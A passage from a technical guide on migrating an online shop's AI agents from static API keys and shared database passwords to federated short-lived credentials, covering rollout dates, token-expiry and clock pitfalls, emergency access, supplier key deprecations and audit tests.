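The library uses the first credential it finds. If someone sets up federation through environment variables but leaves `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` in the container, the library uses the key without an error or warning. An engineer who tests the agent by asking it a question gets a normal answer, which shows only that some credential worked.

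Anthropic's `ant auth status` command shows which credential source is in use. The engineer should run it inside the agent's container, because a laptop has different environment variables. It should show the API key before the key is removed and federation afterwards. If it still shows the key, another copy is reaching the container, perhaps from the build system's secrets or a shell profile.

The command is a separate program, so it presumably can't detect a key that the agent's code passes directly to the library. A key passed this way comes first on the list and overrides any other credential, so the engineer should also search the code for such a key and read the library's debug log.

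In Apache Airflow, a tool for scheduling jobs, an `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` in a worker's environment also overrides federation, according to Airflow's *Anthropic Connection*. One worker can run many jobs, so a single leftover variable can put all of them back on the static key. Google's libraries accept a Gemini key in either `GEMINI_API_KEY` or `GOOGLE_API_KEY`, and they use `GOOGLE_API_KEY` if both are set, according to the copy of Google's documentation kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026). Replacing the key in `GEMINI_API_KEY` may therefore have no effect.

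The override makes it easy to go back. If the support agent fails on federation, the engineer restores the variable and restarts the agent, which then uses the key again with no other change. But an automatic rollback can also restore the key unintentionally. If a bad update in February makes the deployment system restore January's configuration, which includes the key, the agent recovers but is back on the static key. The shop should run `ant auth status` after every deployment, at least until it has disabled the key.

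### Watching for remaining use

Claude's audit logs record each exchange and request under the agent's service account. The shop can check that all twelve agents appear there, and then that use of the old key has dropped to zero. If an agent appears in the logs but the old key is still in use, one copy of that agent may not have been switched.

Once all twelve agents have moved to their own credentials, nobody should be using the old key. Any request that still uses it comes from a forgotten program, someone's laptop or a thief, and is much easier to investigate now that it isn't mixed in with the agents' requests.

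However, an account with a usage count of zero may still be in use. Google's newer Gemini keys act as a service account, but requests made with them don't appear in that account's usage metrics, according to a Google warning shown in Tech Dev Notes. An administrator who checked only those metrics could delete an account that an agent is still using.

### A dated plan for twelve agents

December is a bad month for an online shop to change how its agents log in. Keboola, which runs data pipelines on the Snowflake data platform, moved its own cutover from August to September 2026 so that customers' staff wouldn't be on holiday if something broke, according to its *Action Required*.

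The shop therefore starts on 4 January 2027. The database password goes first because it ranked highest, and the Claude key follows two weeks later:

| Stage | Database password | Claude key | Condition for moving on | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the new method | 4 January | 18 January | Every agent can get a credential in a test, and an agent outside the rules can't | Delete the new rules; the agents are still using the old secret |
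| Move the stock agent | 11 January | 25 January | A week without login failures, and only the new identity in the log | Restore the old secret and restart the agent |
| Move the other agents | 18 January | 1 February | Every agent has done its normal work with the new method | Restore the old secret for the agent that failed |
| Watch the old secret | 1 February | 15 February | Four weeks without use, including a month-end | Trace the remaining user and move it |
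| Disable the old secret | 1 March | 15 March | No failures by 12 April | Re-enable it, with a named owner and an end date |
| Delete it and ban new ones | 12 April | 12 April | The auditor's tests pass | Issue a new secret under a recorded exception |

The shop switches the stock agent first because that agent only reads the database, so a mistake can't change an order. The shop keeps the old secrets disabled but not deleted until after the end of March, so that any quarterly job still using one fails while the shop can still turn it back on.

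In PostgreSQL, `ALTER ROLE shop_agents NOLOGIN` disables the shared account, and `LOGIN` restores it. The engineer should close open connections at the same time, or an agent that is already connected could keep working for weeks and then fail at its next restart.

Under this plan, a thief can use a stolen copy of the database password until 1 March. A team that could tolerate a failed month-end job might instead disable the password after one week in which nothing uses it. That is probably the better choice if the password protects customer data.

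### Problems that static keys hid

Short-lived tokens depend on correct clocks and a working identity provider, so some faults appear only after the switch.

#### Tasks that outlast a token

Suppose an agent takes six hours to rewrite the shop's product descriptions, using tokens that last 20 minutes. Anthropic's library replaces each token after 18 minutes, so the job uses 20 tokens, and the agent's code doesn't have to handle the replacements. A script that fetches one token at the start and keeps it will stop working after 20 minutes. The shop should look for such scripts before the switch, because a short test won't reveal them.

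A longer-lived token may be the only quick fix for a program that nobody can change. Google Cloud's *Restrict IAM service account usage* says that a service account's access tokens last at most an hour by default, but an administrator can raise the limit to 12 hours for named accounts. A stolen token could then also work for up to 12 times as long, so the exception should have an end date.

An agent that gets an "expired token" reply can fetch a new token and try once more. For refunds, the payment service has to recognise the second attempt as the same refund.

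#### Clocks

The agent timestamps each DPoP proof with its own clock. If that clock is 90 seconds slow and the payment service accepts proofs for only 60 seconds after their timestamp, the service rejects every proof. The error message may show only that the proof is invalid, so engineers can waste hours checking keys.

A slow clock can also make an agent keep a token too long. If the agent compares the token's expiry time with a clock that is three minutes slow, it will present an expired token for up to three minutes. Counting the seconds since the token was received avoids this, as long as the clock doesn't jump. Laptops and suspended virtual machines are likely to have trouble when they wake up.

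The shop should synchronise every machine's clock before the first stage and set an alert for errors of more than a few seconds. Some of those clocks may have been wrong for years without anyone noticing.

#### Outages at the login service

On 21 November 2026, Snowflake customers in one region had intermittent trouble signing in, including through OAuth. Pingoru's *INC20000369* (2026), a copy of the status notice, lists the start as 05:33 UTC and the first notice as 06:52. An agent that renewed its token every 18 minutes would have tried at least four times in those 79 minutes. The shop should therefore set an alert on its own agents' failed logins rather than wait for a supplier's announcement.

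Because the failures were intermittent, an agent that retried would often have succeeded. The delay between retries should grow and vary slightly at random, or twelve agents will all call a failing service at the same moment.

Keeping the old API key as an automatic fallback leaves the shop with a live static key. An attacker who could block an agent's access to the token service could force the agent back onto that key. If the key were in the usual environment variable, Claude's library would use it all the time, not just as a fallback.

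### Emergency access

The people who repair the identity provider need "break-glass" access, a way to log in while it is down. Snowflake added one-time passcodes as a second login factor for this purpose, according to its *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*.

The shop could keep two emergency administrator accounts for each important service. Their logins shouldn't pass through the usual identity provider, and each should require a physical security key that a manager keeps in a safe. Any login should alert several people. Someone should test both accounts every quarter, because an account that nobody has tried for a long time may well have stopped working.

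Most agents don't need their own emergency access. Customers can wait an hour for the support agent to draft a reply, and the shop's staff can answer urgent tickets. If an agent can't stop, an administrator can use an emergency account to create a key for that agent alone, set it to expire within a few hours, and delete it afterwards. The ban on new keys needs an exception for this. On Google Cloud, an administrator can tag a service account and exempt tagged accounts from the policy.

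Some teams will keep a spare key in a safe because it saves ten minutes during an outage. It is still a static key, so they should record it in the inventory, keep it disabled and replace it after any use.

### Developers' laptops

A laptop can't fetch a token from the shop's Kubernetes cluster. For Claude, developers can instead run `ant auth login` and sign in as themselves, without handling an API key. Their requests then appear under their own names, which is right because a person is directing the work.

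Old keys last longest on laptops. A developer may have put `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` in a shell profile two years ago and forgotten it. Every terminal loads the key, which overrides the new login as it does on a server. If a developer is on parental leave, their laptop may be off for the whole watching period, and its requests may then fail on their first day back.

The shop should ask developers to run `ant auth status` on their laptops before it disables the key, and send them the exact line to delete. It should also expect a few complaints on 15 March, which will reveal copies of the key that the scan missed.

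### A key that has leaked

A leaked key can't wait until March. The shop should revoke it first and repair the agents afterwards.

Google's checklist for leaked Gemini keys, as Abbi Labs reports it, instead puts creating and deploying a new key before disabling the old one. This avoids downtime but gives the thief more time. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* cites a developer who faced $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of a theft, or about $1,700 an hour. At that rate, half an hour spent deploying a new key costs about $850, which might be less than the cost of stopping twelve agents. But a thief with the database password could copy every customer's address in the same half hour, so the shop should accept the downtime when replacing that password.

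Federation makes this decision easier even before the agents use it. Once the shop has finished the first stage of its plan, an engineer can revoke the leaked Claude key, remove the variable and restart the agents, which then log in through federation. That is a good reason to set up federation for all twelve agents early, even if the shop switches them over slowly.

After revoking the key, the shop should check what was done with it, including any accounts created with it, starting from the earliest date the key could have leaked.

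A cloud provider may disable an exposed key before the customer does. Since 16 June 2024, Google Cloud has by default disabled service-account keys that it finds in public code. An agent that uses such a key may then stop working at any hour. Customers can opt out, but Google Cloud strongly recommends leaving this protection on. It notifies the project's owners and security contacts, so someone should monitor at least one of those addresses.

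### When the supplier sets the deadline

Several large suppliers have withdrawn old credentials from all their customers at once, or blocked the creation of new ones of the same kind. Their experience is the best available evidence of what goes wrong, because they couldn't choose only the easy cases.

#### npm's classic tokens

GitHub runs npm, the main library of JavaScript packages. Developers and build systems used long-lived "classic" tokens to publish packages there and to install private ones. GitHub decided to revoke all of them, but the date kept changing:

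| Date of notice | Revocation date given |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Mid-November |
| 16 October 2025 | Early November |
| 5 November 2025 | 19 November |
| 9 December 2025 | That day |

The first date comes from GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025), the second from an email that npm (2025) sent to a package maintainer, and the third from GitHub's *npm security update* (2025). npm finally revoked the classic tokens on 9 December, as GitHub announced in *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).

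In November, changes to an older login address had already broken some tools, mainly for users of versions 1 and 2 of the package manager Yarn. GitHub temporarily restored the address but made it issue tokens that expired after two hours.

After the revocation, build systems that still had a classic token got "401 Unauthorized" errors. The better replacement was trusted publishing, npm's form of federation, but CircleCI's *npm is seeing error code E401 / 401 unauthorized from NPM registry* explains that CircleCI was still working to become an approved publisher. Its customers could instead create a newer type of token. These tokens last seven days by default and 90 at most, so anyone who accepted the default would have had the same failure a week later.

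The change also affected teams that didn't publish anything. ApostropheCMS's *npm cheat sheet* warned that installing private packages would stop working too. An inventory that lists only credentials with write access would have missed the ones used for these installs.

GitHub is now restricting the newer tokens as well. For unattended jobs, it let customers create tokens that skip two-factor authentication, the second proof of identity that people provide to npm. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) announced in July that these tokens could no longer manage accounts or create other tokens. GitHub plans to stop them from publishing packages directly in January 2027. A team that took the quick replacement in December 2025 will then have to migrate again after about 13 months. Where federation is available, adopting it in the first migration is usually worth the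 extra effort.

#### Snowflake's service passwords

Snowflake planned to block password-only logins for both people and software by November 2025. It gave customers who were slow to switch a temporary account type, `LEGACY_SERVICE`, that let a program keep using a password. Snowflake later moved the final date to August 2026, and in October 2025 it moved the date again, to October 2026. It said customers had found the original milestones too complex.

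Snowflake scheduled the last stage account by account between August and October. The rule doesn't cover trial accounts or reader accounts, and Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) describes a "Manage Extension" feature for customers that need more time. So an auditor can't assume an account has lost its passwords just because October is over.

Other companies' instructions went out of date as the deadline moved. *Important Update* (Ishmukhamedov, 2026), an Alteryx help page edited in June, still gave the deadline as March 2026. The shop should take dates from the supplier's notice for the shop's account.

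Dependencies can easily stay hidden. Keboola had already blocked direct logins to some password-based workspaces in January, but its platform still connected to them internally, so a workspace could support an important job even though nobody had logged in to it for months. Keboola warned that it couldn't see every such case from outside.

Some of Keboola's migrations were permanent. A customer that switched a workspace to key-pair login couldn't switch it back, so the only safe way to test the new method was to start with a less important workspace. Customers who did nothing would have to make the same change later, with broken jobs and no chance to test.

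As a replacement, Keboola told customers to paste a private key into the job's settings. That is better than a password, but the key is still a static secret that a team has to remove after meeting the supplier's deadline. Snowflake also supports federation, which is stronger because it avoids storing a key at all.

#### Google Cloud's ban on new keys

Google Cloud says it blocks the creation of service-account keys by default in every organisation created on or after 3 May 2024, and in some created earlier that year. It said that existing organisations would see no change.

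This avoided the breakage that npm caused because existing keys kept working. If an older organisation turns the policy on, even its keys from 2019 keep working, and by default they never expire. The shop should ban new keys early to stop adding to the problem, but it will still have to remove the existing ones to complete the migration.

An administrator can also remove the policy with one command. *GCP IAM*, a help page from the compliance software company Scytale, tells customers to set the policy to "Not Enforced" so that they can create a key. When an outside product requires this, the shop should first ask whether the product supports federation. If it doesn't, an exception for one service account is safer than turning the policy off for everyone.

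#### Gemini's old keys

Google has also begun retiring keys for its AI models. Truffle Security had found nearly 3,000 public Google keys that could call Gemini. Developers had created many of them years earlier for services such as Maps. On 19 June 2026, Google stopped accepting keys that weren't restricted to specific services.

Google planned to refuse all older "standard" keys by September. Abbi Labs' guide, updated on 29 November, mentions only the June restriction as in force, so customers should check whether their standard keys still work.

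The replacement keys are still static, but they belong to a service account, can call only Gemini by default, and stop working soon after Google detects a leak. In *Account restricted to AQ. prefix keys*, a forum thread about the change, one user guesses that older versions of the agent programs OpenClaw and OpenCode reject the new keys because the programs expect the old format. If so, the agent fails before it contacts Google. Updating the agents' software before changing their credentials makes such failures easier to diagnose.

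### Tests for an auditor

Five short tests give better evidence that the migration has worked than a screenshot of a settings page, which an auditor shouldn't accept as proof. However, each test can appear to pass when something is still wrong.

#### The service refuses the old key

Before the shop disables the old key, the auditor sends a harmless request with it and confirms that the request succeeds. After the shop disables the key, the auditor repeats the request from the same machine, and the service should return an authentication error. The shop has to keep one copy of the key in its secret store for this test and destroy it afterwards.

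Without the first request, a failure proves little, because the auditor may have mistyped the key, reached a spending limit or used a machine that a firewall blocks. The account may also have a second key that nobody tested, so the auditor should check the service's list of active keys.

Accounts with several login methods need special care. Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub* flags people who sign in securely through their employer but still have an old password without a second factor. A thief with that password could log in and set up their own second factor. For accounts used by programs, Orb's *snowflake password deprecation* marks deleting the old password as optional once the account has the `SERVICE` type. This is reasonable because Snowflake doesn't accept passwords from such accounts, but deleting the password has no downside and leaves one less thing to check.

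#### A bound token fails on another machine

The auditor tries a copied token from a second machine, first with no proof of possession and then with a proof made using a different key. The service should refuse both attempts.

The result is meaningless if the token expired on the way or the second machine couldn't reach the service. To rule out expiry, the agent should use the same token successfully just before and just after the auditor's attempts. If the service accepts ordinary bearer tokens, one should also work from the second machine, which would show that the machine can reach the service.

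The test can pass even when the agent's private key is in an ordinary file, so the auditor should also copy the agent's files and try to sign a proof on the second machine. If that works, the token is bound to the key, but the key isn't bound to the hardware.

Claude's federation returns bearer tokens, so the copied token will probably work. The auditor should record this as a known limit, along with the token's lifetime, rather than leave Claude out of the test.

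#### Stopping one agent leaves the others working

The shop disables the stock agent's identity, and the auditor checks that the stock agent stops and the other eleven continue.

Testing too soon after revoking an identity can give a false pass, because a second agent that shares the identity without the auditor's knowledge keeps working until its current token expires. If tokens last 20 minutes, the auditor should wait at least that long and then have every agent make a new request, since an idle agent looks healthy whether or not it can log in.

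The auditor should also check that the stock agent fails at each service it uses. If the agent can still call Claude half an hour later, it is probably using a leftover key.

#### A log entry names one agent

The auditor has one agent make a harmless change, and a colleague who wasn't told which one has to name it from the log.

The colleague may succeed only because the log contains a name that the agent's software reported about itself, like the client names the shop used to trace its database connections. To test this, the auditor can have the support agent report its name as `stock-agent` and make another change. If the log attributes that change to the stock agent, the service is recording the reported name without verifying it. The auditor can also compare two copies of an entry from different days, in case a restart changes the ID and breaks the link to the agent.

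#### Nobody can create a new static key

The auditor asks an administrator who normally has permission to create keys to try to make one. On Google Cloud, the older version of the policy should produce this error:

```text
FAILED_PRECONDITION: Key creation is not allowed on this service account.
```

A "permission denied" message is a false pass, because it shows only that this person can't create keys. Someone with more rights might succeed.

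The test may also cover only one kind of key. Google Cloud has separate policies for creating service-account keys, uploading a public key generated elsewhere, and creating API keys that act as a service account. The auditor should try all three in more than one project and ask for the list of exempt accounts.

Some services have no setting that forbids new keys. For these, an organization can limit who may create keys and compare the current list of keys with the expected list every day. Anthropic's key list makes this comparison possible for Claude.

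An administrator could also turn the policy on for the audit and off again the next day. Google Cloud's *Want your cloud to be more secure?* recommends searching the logs for policy changes and covertly created keys. The auditor should search back to the day the shop introduced the ban, and the shop should set an alert for both events.
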